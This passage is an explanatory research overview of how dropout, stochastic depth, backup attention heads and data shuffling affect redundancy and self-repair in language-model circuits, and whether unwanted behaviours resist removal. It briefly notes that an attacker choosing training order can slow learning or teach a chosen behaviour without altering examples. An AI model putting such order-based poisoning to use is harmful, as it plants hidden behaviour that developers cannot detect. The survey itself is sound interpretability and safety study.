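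The editing experiments used BERT, a model that fills in missing words. One version had trained without dropout and the other with p = 0.1. Liu and colleagues took facts that link a subject to an object through a relation, such as a country to its capital, and shuffled the objects within each relation. They then edited the model to give the new, false answers, and tested it on phrasings that they had not used for the edit. They used two methods:

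- **MEND** changes the model's weights. A small auxiliary network takes the ordinary gradient for the new fact, together with the input to the layer, and converts them into a weight change. Training teaches the auxiliary network to make the new fact stick without disturbing unrelated facts.
- **ReFT** leaves the model's own weights alone. It learns a small correction to the model's internal activity, which in this experiment it applied at four layers.

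With enough pretraining, MEND worked better on the model without dropout, and the difference was statistically significant across five random seeds. ReFT worked equally well on both models. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads the model to store several independent copies of each fact, which makes the weights harder to edit. ReFT would be less affected because it can correct the model's activity without finding every copy.

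But the difference with MEND was at most about half a percentage point, with both models' success rates between roughly 99.2 and 99.7 per cent. Since nearly every edit succeeded, success rates could hardly have shown a larger difference. The number of steps needed to change a fact would have been a more sensitive measure.

MEND also differs from ordinary gradient descent. Its auxiliary network is trained on the same model that it edits, so it could learn to change several copies of a fact at once. Plain fine-tuning might therefore reveal a larger effect of dropout, or none. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the facts had copies. The model without dropout was also the better language model, which might itself have made it easier to edit. They edited ordinary facts, and nothing suggests that these reinforced themselves or resisted change.

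The result is weak evidence for duplication. It also suggests that dropout at p = 0.1 does not make stored facts very hard to change, at least for a method designed to do so. The editing was done with dropout off, so any spare copies could shield each other.

A stronger effect might appear after heavier dropout, or if training started with dropout and then continued without it. Labach and colleagues describe annealed dropout, which gradually lowers the rate to zero. Liu and colleagues tried stopping dropout after 35 per cent of training, but their editing comparison included only models with constant dropout or none.

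A network fine-tuned with dropout can also lose what it has already learned. Srivastava and colleagues used dropout to fine-tune networks that had first trained without it, and worried that the noise might wipe out the earlier learning. This happened when the learning rate was about as high as they would use for a new network. With a lower learning rate, the networks seemed to keep the earlier learning and became more accurate than with ordinary fine-tuning. The high learning rate might have erased the earlier learning even without dropout, but they do not report that comparison, so the role of dropout remains uncertain.

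### Why large language models mostly do without dropout

Liu and colleagues found that dropout made language models worse overall. They trained BERT and two versions of Pythia, a model that predicts the next word, one with 160 million weights and the other with 1.4 billion. They trained each model on its text only once. The models without dropout had a lower loss and scored higher on grammar tests and, after fine-tuning, on questions about a text. They scored slightly higher on a test of logical inference. Higher dropout rates did more harm, and using dropout only early in training was still worse than leaving it out.

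Developers had already been reducing their use of dropout. According to Liu and colleagues, the original transformer used a dropout rate of 0.3, and BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used 0.1. The developers of LLaMA, an open model from 2023, reported no dropout, and by 2025 developers normally trained large language models without it. Dropout is mainly used to reduce overfitting, and a model trained on each text only once is unlikely to overfit.

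Dropout is still common when developers fine-tune a model on a small data set and go through it several times. Liu and colleagues used rates of 0.1 and 0.15 for this. But a circuit that forms in pretraining without dropout forms with all its units present, so dropout can't have broken it up or duplicated it. To get either effect in a large model, developers would have to add dropout and, judging by these results, accept a somewhat worse model.

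### The size of the piece that goes missing

Dropout can only train a network to work without the parts it removes. For example, Labach and colleagues note that dropping single values in a convolutional layer has little effect, because the network can recover the information from similar values nearby in the same channel. Spatial dropout solves this by removing whole channels.

Networks that process a sequence step by step have the opposite problem. If dropout applies to the connections that carry information from one step to the next, its noise prevents the network from retaining anything for long. With a dropout probability of 0.1 and a new mask at every step, a value stored in one unit would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving 50 steps. Dropout clearly breaks up a useful circuit here, so developers use specialised versions that avoid the problem.

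Stochastic depth removes much larger pieces. It works on residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input:

new state = old state + block(old state)

In the schedule that Huang and colleagues prefer, block number l out of L survives a training step with probability

sₗ = 1 − (l/L) × (1 − s_L)

where s_L is the survival probability of the last block. With 54 blocks and s_L = 0.5, the first block survives 99 per cent of the time and block 27 survives 75 per cent of the time. After training, Huang and colleagues multiply each block's output by its survival probability. *Intermediate Loss Regularization for CTC-based Speech Recognition* (2021) describes a version that instead divides by this probability during training, and uses 0.7 for the last block.

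Under this schedule, a circuit that needs all of the first ten blocks would be complete in 59 per cent of training steps, compared with only 0.2 per cent for one that needs all of the last ten. If the blocks' outputs simply added up, stochastic depth would also add the same kind of penalty as dropout, with a factor of (1 − sₗ)/sₗ for each block, which is about 0.009 for the first block and 1 for the last. But each block also changes the input to later blocks, so this formula is only a rough guide.

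Stochastic depth keeps or drops all the units in a block together. It can therefore discourage dependence between blocks, but not between the units of a circuit that fits inside one block.

### Residual networks without any special training

Stochastic depth improved accuracy in several of Huang and colleagues' experiments. It reduced the error from 6.41 to 5.25 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but raised it slightly on the much larger ImageNet, from 21.78 to 21.98 per cent. One of their explanations for the improvements is that training this way resembles training an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. L blocks can be kept or skipped in 2^L ways, and each training step updates one of the resulting networks.

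Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, argue that ordinary residual networks already behave this way. Information can go through each block or around it, so a network with three blocks has eight paths from input to output, and one with 54 blocks has 2^54.

Researchers deleted blocks from a 54-block residual network that had been trained without stochastic depth. Deleting any single block made no noticeable difference, except for a modest effect from the few blocks that reduce the size of the image. Performance declined gradually as they deleted more blocks or swapped the positions of more blocks. In an ordinary 15-layer network, which has no connections that bypass layers, deleting any layer reduced performance to chance.

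Short paths explain much of this resilience. If ten of the 54 blocks are missing, about 10 per cent of the paths through ten blocks remain intact, compared with only 0.04 per cent of the paths through 27 blocks. Veit and colleagues found that nearly all the gradient in training came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks. They then trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step. Its error was 5.96 per cent, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10 per cent.

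A network trained with stochastic depth was only slightly more resilient in the same deletion test, and the improvement was mainly in the blocks that reduce the image size. The network's blocks already depended so little on one another that stochastic depth could not separate them much further. Most of the independence in these networks came from the architecture.

The comparison with an ensemble is limited, however, because the members of a true ensemble have separate weights, whereas all paths through a block share that block's weights. An unwanted circuit in one block would therefore affect the half of all paths that pass through it. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (Littwin and Wolf, 2016) shows that most of the effective paths are shorter than half the network's depth at the start of training and get longer as training continues. Blocks may therefore become more dependent on one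 another.

### Layers that can stand in for their neighbours

LayerDrop, a version of stochastic depth for transformers, had a much clearer effect. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, designed it so that developers could train one large model and later remove layers to get a smaller, faster one. They explicitly aimed for redundancy between groups of weights. In most experiments, each layer had the same 20 per cent chance of being skipped, rather than a chance that grew with depth.

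A 16-layer language model trained with LayerDrop still worked after every other layer was removed. Without further training, the remaining eight layers had a perplexity of 20.78. Fine-tuning improved this only to 20.56, so the layers had very little left to adjust to. The shortened models did better than small models trained from scratch. Models trained without LayerDrop performed poorly when they lost layers.

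A network may have enough natural resilience to lose a few layers and still need special training to lose half. This could reconcile the result with that of Veit and colleagues, whose networks tolerated missing blocks without any preparation. Those networks had 54 blocks and were already much worse after losing 20, while Fan and colleagues removed half the layers of a much shallower network. The two studies also used different architectures and tasks.

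After training with LayerDrop, the damage from removing eight layers depended heavily on which eight were removed. Removing every other layer worked well, but removing the first half or the last half was particularly harmful. This suggests that the layers had become neither interchangeable nor independent with separate, equally important jobs, since in either case removing any eight should do about the same damage.

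This suggests that layers could stand in for their neighbours but not for distant layers. Removing every other layer leaves each missing layer with at least one neighbour that does a similar job, whereas removing a whole half leaves nothing nearby to replace it. Fan and colleagues also found that the first and last layers mattered most, because they process the input and turn the result into a prediction. Losing end layers could account for part of the damage from removing a half, so a better test would remove blocks of adjacent layers from the middle of the network.

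Later work has used the same resilience to save computing power. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) reports that models trained with stochastic depth can skip layers after deployment. This helps developers with limited hardware, but it could make unwanted behaviours harder to remove, because deleting the layer that seems responsible may accomplish little if neighbouring layers can do the same job. Retraining might still work, since gradient descent can change all of those layers at once. However, Fan and colleagues tested only how well their models kept useful abilities, not how easily they lost unwanted ones.

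## Networks that repair themselves without random training

Fan and colleagues had to train a transformer with missing layers before it could work without half of them. Language models often compensate for smaller losses without that preparation. When researchers remove a component that seems important, later components sometimes make up for much of the loss immediately. This self-repair would be strong evidence that random training builds backup components only if it didn't also appear in models trained without dropout or stochastic depth.

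### Direct and total effects

A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the model calculates the scores from the final total.

Suppose component A adds 2 points to the correct word's score, and a later component B adds 0.5. The direct effect of A is the 2 points it adds itself, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is the change in the score when a researcher removes A and lets the later components respond. If B then adds 1.7 instead of 0.5, the score falls by only 0.8. The difference between the two effects is the self-repair, here 1.2 points:

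self-repair = direct effect − fall in the score after removal

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use this measure for single attention heads.

A high figure for self-repair doesn't prove that a network contains spare copies, because a different process can produce the same figure. Suppose A adds 1 point, and a later component reads A's output and subtracts 0.7. Removing A also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The formula gives 0.7 points of self-repair, although nothing has taken over A's work. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues call the subtraction erasure in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), and Rushing and Nanda call its disappearance anti-erasure.

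### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented backup components belong to a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Three attention heads, known as name movers, produce much of this behavior by copying that name to the end of the sentence. The usual measure of success is the margin, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

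*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main heads lowers the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensate, and their combined direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups at once does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each group separately.

Gong and colleagues also removed the main heads while holding the backups at their normal outputs to stop them from responding. This caused a further loss of 0.57 points, which confirms that the backups' response supports the answer. The loss is smaller than the earlier 1.11-point rise in the backups' contribution, perhaps because other parts of the network also compensated.

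These heads are nearly the opposite of co-adapted units, because a backup matters most when the main heads are absent.

Backups are hard to find because they may do almost nothing until something else fails. Gong and colleagues look for them with conditional co-ablation, which removes each candidate head twice, once from the intact network and once after removing the main heads:

score = effect of removing the candidate after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact network

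Here the effect is a measure of how much the whole set of next-word scores changes. Three imaginary heads show what the subtraction does:

| Head | Effect in the intact network | Effect without the main heads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Important for another reason | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the intact network, the dormant backup and the irrelevant head look the same. Gong and colleagues prove that two components can match on every ordinary measurement (activity, gradient and the effect of removing each one alone) even though only one of them takes over after a failure. No score based on those measurements can distinguish them.

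In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94 per cent of the time. The best score from the intact network did so 67 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage lowered the method's figure to 40 per cent, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

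The method predicted repair less well elsewhere. Its scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, but the average correlation was only about 0.12.

### A model trained without dropout

OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, and the researchers who first traced its name-completion circuit guessed that dropout was why the circuit had backups. McGrath and colleagues tested this guess on a language model with 7 billion weights, which Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, stochastic depth or any other random removal of layers.

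The experiment used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, the researchers replaced the output of one layer with its output on a different prompt, and measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

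Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, but it may still add to it, as some of the experiments that varied the dropout rate suggest. The result also doesn't show where GPT-2's backup heads came from, since two networks can acquire similar features for different reasons. Comparing the amount of repair in the two models wouldn't settle this, because they also differ in size, data and design. Researchers would have to train GPT-2 small again without dropout and look for the backup heads.

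Some of the 70 per cent came from attention layers that took over the removed layer's work, and some came from the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. MLP layers often lower the score of the word the model ranks highest, and they lowered it less after the removal, an effect called anti-erasure. The balance between the two sources changed with depth. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLP layers.

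A network can tolerate some damage to its inputs without special training, and training can greatly increase that tolerance. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on clean number sequences, yet the models could often continue a sequence in which some numbers were missing or wrong. One model's accuracy fell to 50 per cent when 40 per cent of the input was corrupted, but after fine-tuning on moderately corrupted sequences it could tolerate 90 per cent corruption. Dropout could similarly strengthen a capacity for self-repair that would exist without it, though this is only an analogy, because replacing inputs is different from removing internal components.

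### Other explanations for self-repair

Self-repair seems wasteful, because nobody removes layers from a model in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that it might be useful during training. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component, this would act as a kind of "natural dropout", and training would favour networks that still work without that component. The backups would then still result from randomness in training, but the randomness would come from the updates and not from a deliberate mask. They present this as a conjecture and did not test it.

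Some self-repair needs no backup at all. Before a transformer calculates its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length, a step called normalisation. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains:

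new score = (old divisor / new divisor) × (old score − direct effect)

Suppose the old score is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the old divisor is 2 per cent larger than the new one. The new score is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. More than a third of the loss has disappeared, although no later component has responded.

Rushing and Nanda tested for self-repair by removing single attention heads from the one-billion-parameter Pythia model and measuring the results on a million tokens of ordinary text. They found it for many heads in the later layers, including the last. No attention or MLP layer comes after the last layer's heads in Pythia, so only the final normalisation can compensate for their loss. On the text where a head mattered most, normalisation offset roughly 30 per cent of the head's direct effect across several models. Rushing and Nanda treat this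 figure as a rough guide, because repair varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

Normalisation doesn't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation divisors fixed, the backup heads retained about 80 per cent of their increase in importance, while other heads lost most of theirs.

Anti-erasure may be more widespread. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that each layer tends to cancel part of the previous layer's output in five of the seven model families they studied. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs that point the same way, 0 for unrelated outputs and −1 for opposite ones. Neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, while layers farther apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent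 after 5 per cent of training, visible after 21 per cent and stronger later. How much the second layer cancels also depends on the strength of the first, so removing the first layer would remove some of the cancellation too.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi were the two families without this pattern, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason. This would fit the earlier example of two units with outputs of 3 and −2, where dropout penalized large outputs that cancel. Dropout might then reduce one source of self-repair, anti-erasure, while increasing another, spare copies. But two families are weak evidence. They differ from the others in more than dropout, and a dropout step in a model's design doesn't show what rate its developers used.

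Rushing and Nanda favour a more general explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and many layers reduce whatever error is left in it. Several heads can make the same correction, and once the first has made it, the others have nothing left to correct. If a researcher removes the first head, the next one makes the correction instead. The backup heads in GPT-2 small behave this way. They copy names in some other kinds of text, and they start copying them in this task if they receive the residual stream as it was before the main heads acted.

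If this is right, a backup that is dormant on one task may be in regular use elsewhere. Ordinary gradient descent could then build and maintain it because it is useful there, even without randomly removing heads.

Rushing and Nanda also found heads that contribute more when their own output is added to their input, which they call "self-reinforcing". The term describes a single calculation with fixed weights, not an effect of training.

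The hypothesis doesn't cover every head. Rushing and Nanda saw little sign of repair for induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, or for heads that attend to the previous word. Another proposed cause of self-repair is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has separate directions for, so the features overlap. McGrath and colleagues mention it but don't develop it.

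Repair also has limits when a larger group of heads is removed. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights alone to work out which heads can pass information to which others, and sorted the heads into communities. Removing the community that contained all five induction heads and two of the three name movers cut the model's ability to copy patterns from its context by 94.7 per cent. In six models, deleting two dimensions of the residual stream cut that ability by 82 to 96 per cent, so spare heads are little help if they all depend on the same channel.

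### Stability over training

If heads can cover for one another, a behaviour might persist while the heads behind it change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* by tracing the circuits for four simple tasks, including name completion, across the training of Pythia models. The models had 70 million to 2.8 billion weights and were trained on 300 billion tokens.

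The heads changed function surprisingly late. In the model with 160 million weights, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head continued sequences, such as following "11" with "12". It lost this function towards the end of training, just as a head in a later layer gained it. Performance on the tasks remained steady.

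The method for completing names also stayed much the same. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from that name, and a third group copies the remaining name. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each of these stages depended on the expected heads, and found no dramatic shift once the circuit had formed.

These changes show that a head can lose an established role during ordinary training, with the work moving to other parts of the network while the behaviour continues. The method persisted, but this is not entrenchment, because the method was useful for predicting text.

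The sudden loss of a name mover also looks like the kind of event the natural dropout conjecture requires. But the head could equally have stopped working because other heads had become better at the job, in which case nothing broke. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may have helped keep performance steady, but they did not test this. One test would be to remove the head shortly before it stopped working and see whether the heads that later replaced it could already take over.

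In larger models, circuits generally kept more of their components from one saved copy to the next. Models of different sizes used broadly the same method for completing names, although the 160-million-weight model lacked one type of head that the larger ones used. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions, and that they studied only one family of models.

### Stability across random seeds

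Retraining the same design with a different random seed changes the starting weights, the order of the data or both. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty such runs and finds that learning is largely stable. The runs passed through similar phases, an initial one from about 1,000 to 10,000 steps and a critical one from about 10,000 to 100,000.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares heads that attend to the previous word in several training runs of a very small Pythia model. The heads developed on strikingly similar schedules but in different places in the network. Some of this variation is trivial, because swapping two heads within a layer doesn't change the network's behaviour, but a shift from one layer to another is a real difference.

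Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) allowed for such swaps in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 designs of small language models, most of them 50 times each, and compared which words each head attended to. For every head in one run, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other runs and averaged the similarities. In a model with eight layers, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Even unrelated heads would score above zero, because the method always picks the best match. The residual stream was much more consistent than the heads that write to it, so different heads apparently produced similar combined results.

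In deeper models, the heads in the middle layers differed more between runs. Weight decay made the heads more alike across runs, especially in the deeper models, and hardly affected how well the models predicted text. This steady, non-random pull on the weights therefore reduced the influence of the random start. In later layers, removing the less consistent heads tended to do relatively more damage, although the correlations were weak.

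In these results, chance seems to decide which circuit gets a strong lead rather than remove that lead, at least for common functions such as attending to the previous word. A head that performs the function appears in every run, and chance influences which head it is. The models' predictions may be less uniform across runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smaller ones never did. Predictions also agreed more for common words than for rare ones.

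### Surviving ablation and surviving training

A circuit that withstands ablation won't necessarily withstand further training. Ablation tests whether the remaining weights can perform the task unchanged, but training can change all of them, including those in backup components.

The earlier formula for two copies of a penalty shows the difference. Suppose the main component has a strength of 1 and its backup a strength of 0.7. Removing the main component then leaves 70 per cent of the output, which is comparable to the repair that McGrath and colleagues measured. If developers train the network to eliminate this output, the backup reduces the pressure on the main component by 70 per cent but does not remove it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the output reaches zero after 21 steps, compared with 10 if there were no backup. (As before, a flat function such as the sigmoid could make this take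 much longer.)

The name-completion circuit is one example. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 sentences that ended with the wrong name, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes through the data, or roughly 3,200 steps, the average margin had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06, meaning the model now strongly preferred the repeated name. The same circuit loses only about a tenth of its margin when researchers remove its three main heads.

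Most of the change took place inside the existing circuit. A name mover switched from promoting the correct name to promoting the repeated one, and heads that had suppressed the correct name now suppressed the repeated one. In a second experiment, the sentences ended with a random name that had not appeared before. The name movers could no longer copy the correct name, and the backups were damaged too.

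Fine-tuning on correct sentences instead strengthened the circuit, and one of the backups began to act as a regular name mover as its contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Self-repair also increased during much of this training for the main head that Chhabra and colleagues examined. They suspect that dropout and the stronger circuit had created more backups, but they did not test either cause.

Retraining the corrupted models on correct sentences restored their performance and most of the original circuit. The correct and corrupted behaviours were each replaced once the data favoured the other, so neither was entrenched. A second circuit, which completes a range of years with a later date, showed the same pattern. In both cases, the fine-tuning examples used the circuit directly, so gradient descent could change it.

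## Whether shuffling the data loosens a circuit or helps to trap it

When Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, the new sentences changed its name-completion circuit because together they pushed the weights in a new direction. The order of the sentences is a separate matter. Shuffling the training examples might disrupt a circuit that relies on a particular order or on certain examples sharing a mini-batch, and the gradient noise from small batches might dislodge a settled circuit. But noise can also keep a network at a point that gradient descent on all the data would leave.

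### Swapping two examples

Suppose training takes a step on example 1 and then a step on example 2. Let θ stand for the starting weights, η for the learning rate, and g₁ and g₂ for the two gradients at θ. The first step moves the weights by −ηg₁, and this slightly changes the gradient for the second. The change depends on H₂, the table of second derivatives for example 2, which shows how each entry of its gradient responds to each weight. After both steps, the weights are approximately

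θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

In the opposite order, the last term is η²H₁g₂ and the rest is the same. Order therefore affects only a term that contains the square of the learning rate, which is usually small.

Suppose the two-weight network starts at a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 and trains on two examples, both with an input of 1, whose targets are 1 and 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on the target of 1 first gives a = 0.5149 and b = 0.2384. Training on it second gives a = 0.5156 and b = 0.2400. The order changes b by about 0.0015, while the two steps together move it by about 0.04. With a learning rate of 0.01, the steps would move b about a tenth as far, but the effect of the order would be about a hundred times smaller.

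Averaged over both orders, the extra term is ½η²(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂), which is ½η² times the gradient of g₁·g₂. The dot product g₁·g₂ measures how far the two examples push the weights in the same direction, so random order nudges the weights very slightly towards places where the examples agree, compared with one combined step. An attacker who picks the order can have a much larger effect, slowing a network's learning or even teaching it a chosen behaviour without altering any examples.

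### Effects that cancel within a batch

A harmful circuit might go uncorrected if it raised the loss on some examples and lowered it on others in the same batch. Suppose a weight in the circuit has a gradient of +1 on example A and −1 on example B. If A and B share a batch, their gradients cancel and the weight doesn't change. Shuffling disrupts any cancellation that depends on the two examples being in the same batch. With a million examples and batches of 256, A and B would share a batch only about once in every 3,900 passes through the data.

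But putting A and B in separate batches achieves little, because the batch with A pushes the weight down and the batch with B pushes it back up. Over the whole pass, the two updates cancel except for the small second-order term.

By the same arithmetic, the way examples are grouped into batches can't protect a circuit that does harm overall. If the gradients on three examples are +3, −1 and −1, they add up to +1 whether or not the examples share a batch. A circuit is protected from plain gradient descent only when its gradients cancel over the whole dataset, and shuffling doesn't change their sum.

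Gradient clipping makes it more important how examples are grouped into batches. With a cap of 1 and one example per batch, the +3 shrinks to +1, and the three gradients add up to −1. Training then increases a weight it should have reduced. If all three examples share a batch, their average is +⅓, which is below the cap, so training reduces the weight as it should. Optimisers that rescale each step can cause similar distortions. Larger random batches make these distortions less likely, because a rare large gradient is averaged with many others before the cap applies.

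It is also hard to see how a circuit would arrange any of this. Most networks process each example separately, so nothing in the calculation for one example depends on the others in its batch. (Batch normalisation, which rescales a unit's outputs using the whole batch, is an exception.)

### The early period when order matters

Small differences in order can have large effects if training amplifies them. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues studied when this happens. They trained image-recognition networks up to a certain step, made two copies of each, and finished training the copies on different random orders. They then tested 30 sets of weights along the straight line between the two finished networks. If the error never rose by as much as two percentage points along the line, they counted the copies as linearly connected.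 Averaging the copies' weights successfully also requires this connection.

When they split the copies at the very start, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except a small one for handwritten digits. Later splits gave connected copies:

| Network | Images | Copies stay connected if split from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
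| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

(An epoch is one pass through the data.) For the two CIFAR-10 networks, the outcome was the same when Frankle and colleagues gave the copies a full-length training run after the split, so the result isn't explained by the later copies having less time to drift apart. The copies differed in the random alterations made to their images as well as in the order of the data.

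Chance therefore affects which solution a network reaches mostly near the start of training. If the order of the early data happens to favor one circuit, reshuffling the remaining data probably won't undo that advantage. However, the test compares whole networks, so two linearly connected networks could still differ in a particular circuit.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested whether the noise was the real cause by removing it. Their two copies saw the same examples in the same order and differed only by one small change to the weights. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to solutions with a high loss between them. After only 0.5 per cent of training, equally small changes had much less effect. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth of the size of the initial weights, still had an effect. An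 untrained network is therefore extremely sensitive to any disturbance, including a change in data order. Larger batches and a slower initial increase in the learning rate reduced this sensitivity but did not eliminate it.

A network with more training is sometimes less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models that had been pretrained for 20,000, 200,000 or 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, the model with the most pretraining diverged the most after small changes at the start of fine-tuning. They suspect that it had overfitted its pretraining data.

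Changing one training text can move a model's weights a long way without taking it to a different solution. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained pairs of models with GPT-2's design that were identical for 199 steps. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 texts in one model's batch. By the end, the weights of the two models were 44.1 per cent as far apart as those of models trained from different seeds, but the rise in loss between them was only 3.0 per cent as large. The models learned the inserted passage from that single exposure and still predicted it better fifty steps later, but by the end of training Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the difference. A new shuffle is a larger disturbance because it changes every later batch.

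Predictions depend on order for longer than the straight-line test suggests. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, copied small character-level language models at several points and gave each copy the remaining data in a different order. They measured how much the finished copies disagreed, compared with models trained separately from the start. If the copies shared a fraction s of their training, the share of the usual disagreement that disappeared was about

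0.857 × s^0.445

This is 11 per cent for copies that split after 1 per cent of training, and 63 per cent for copies that split halfway. By the same formula, even the latest split they tested, five eighths of the way through training, left about 30 per cent of the disagreement. Order did not abruptly stop mattering at any point. But it added little to the effect of different starting weights. Models that differed in both order and starting weights disagreed only about 4 per cent more than models that differed in starting weights alone.

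Sharing a data order doesn't bring different networks together either. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), copies from two separate runs were not linearly connected at the end of training, even though they had split off at the same epoch and trained on the same order from there. Replacing the shuffle with a planned order may not change the general course of training. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares Pythia models trained in random order with models trained on text sorted by three linguistic measures. All passed through the same phases. Random order produced more gradient noise in the smaller models, but this difference narrowed as model size increased.

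### Noise that rearranges a circuit

After the early period, shuffling affects a network mainly through gradient noise. Smaller batches make the noise stronger, and a higher learning rate increases its effect on each weight update, so theorists often measure the noise's strength as the learning rate divided by the batch size.

Noise can determine which of several equally good solutions training ends at. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, show this with a network equivalent to the two-weight one. Its inputs vary, and the target is always the input plus a random error, so any two weights whose product is 1 are equally good on average. Training quickly finds such a pair, for example 4 and 0.25. The weights then drift slowly through other such pairs until both are 1 or both are −1.

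The drift occurs because the noise is weaker there. Among solutions with the same average loss, training behaves approximately as if the loss contained an extra term:

learning rate / (4 × batch size) × average squared gradient on a single example

For this network, the average squared gradient is 4(a² + b²), which is about 64 when the weights are 4 and 0.25, but only 8 when both are 1. Doubling the batch size halves the extra term. The drift would stop if the network could fit every example exactly, because every gradient would then be zero.

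In this case noise changes a circuit's weights without changing what it computes. Both weights are still necessary, so they are no less co-adapted than before. The starting weights, not the noise, determine whether a run settles at 1 or −1.

In larger versions of the network, training doesn't always favor the simplest solution, in which every layer passes its input on unchanged. When the random errors were larger for some outputs than for others, training divided the work unevenly between the layers, and the network did not reach the simplest solution even with weight decay.

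### Noise that keeps a network where it is

Whether noise loosens a settled network depends on the shape of the loss around it. Suppose the network sits in a long valley that has a level floor and narrows towards the middle. Noise keeps pushing the network up the sides, and each time it slides back down, it moves slightly towards a wider part of the valley.

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, describe this in a simple model. The noise acts like an additional loss of

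T × ln(g)

where T is the strength of the noise and g is the curvature across the valley. If the curvature increases tenfold towards the middle, the network faces the equivalent of a hill with a height of 2.3T, although the floor is level.

They found similar hills between image-recognition networks from separate training runs. They constructed a curved path of low loss between two networks and found that the curvature of the loss rose sharply in the middle. Then they placed networks at points along the path and continued training, bringing the weights back to the path every few steps. The networks slid back to one end, even when the loss was slightly higher at that end. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made them return sooner. Without the corrections, the weights would have left the path, so the experiment measures the force along the path and not where a free network would go.

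Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the experiment with copies trained on different data orders. When the copies split later in training, the loss no longer rose between them, but the curvature still did. Noise could therefore help keep a network in its own region even when no rise in loss holds it there. In this picture, noise tends to push a network out of narrow regions and into wide ones, so it would loosen a circuit in a narrow minimum and help hold one in a wide minimum.

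### Held at a local maximum

Noise can even hold a network at a point where the average gradient points away from it. The theory in Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, begins with invariant sets. An invariant set is a region of possible weights that training never leaves once it is inside, whatever the learning rate, the batch size or the choice of batches. Two examples occur in nearly all networks:

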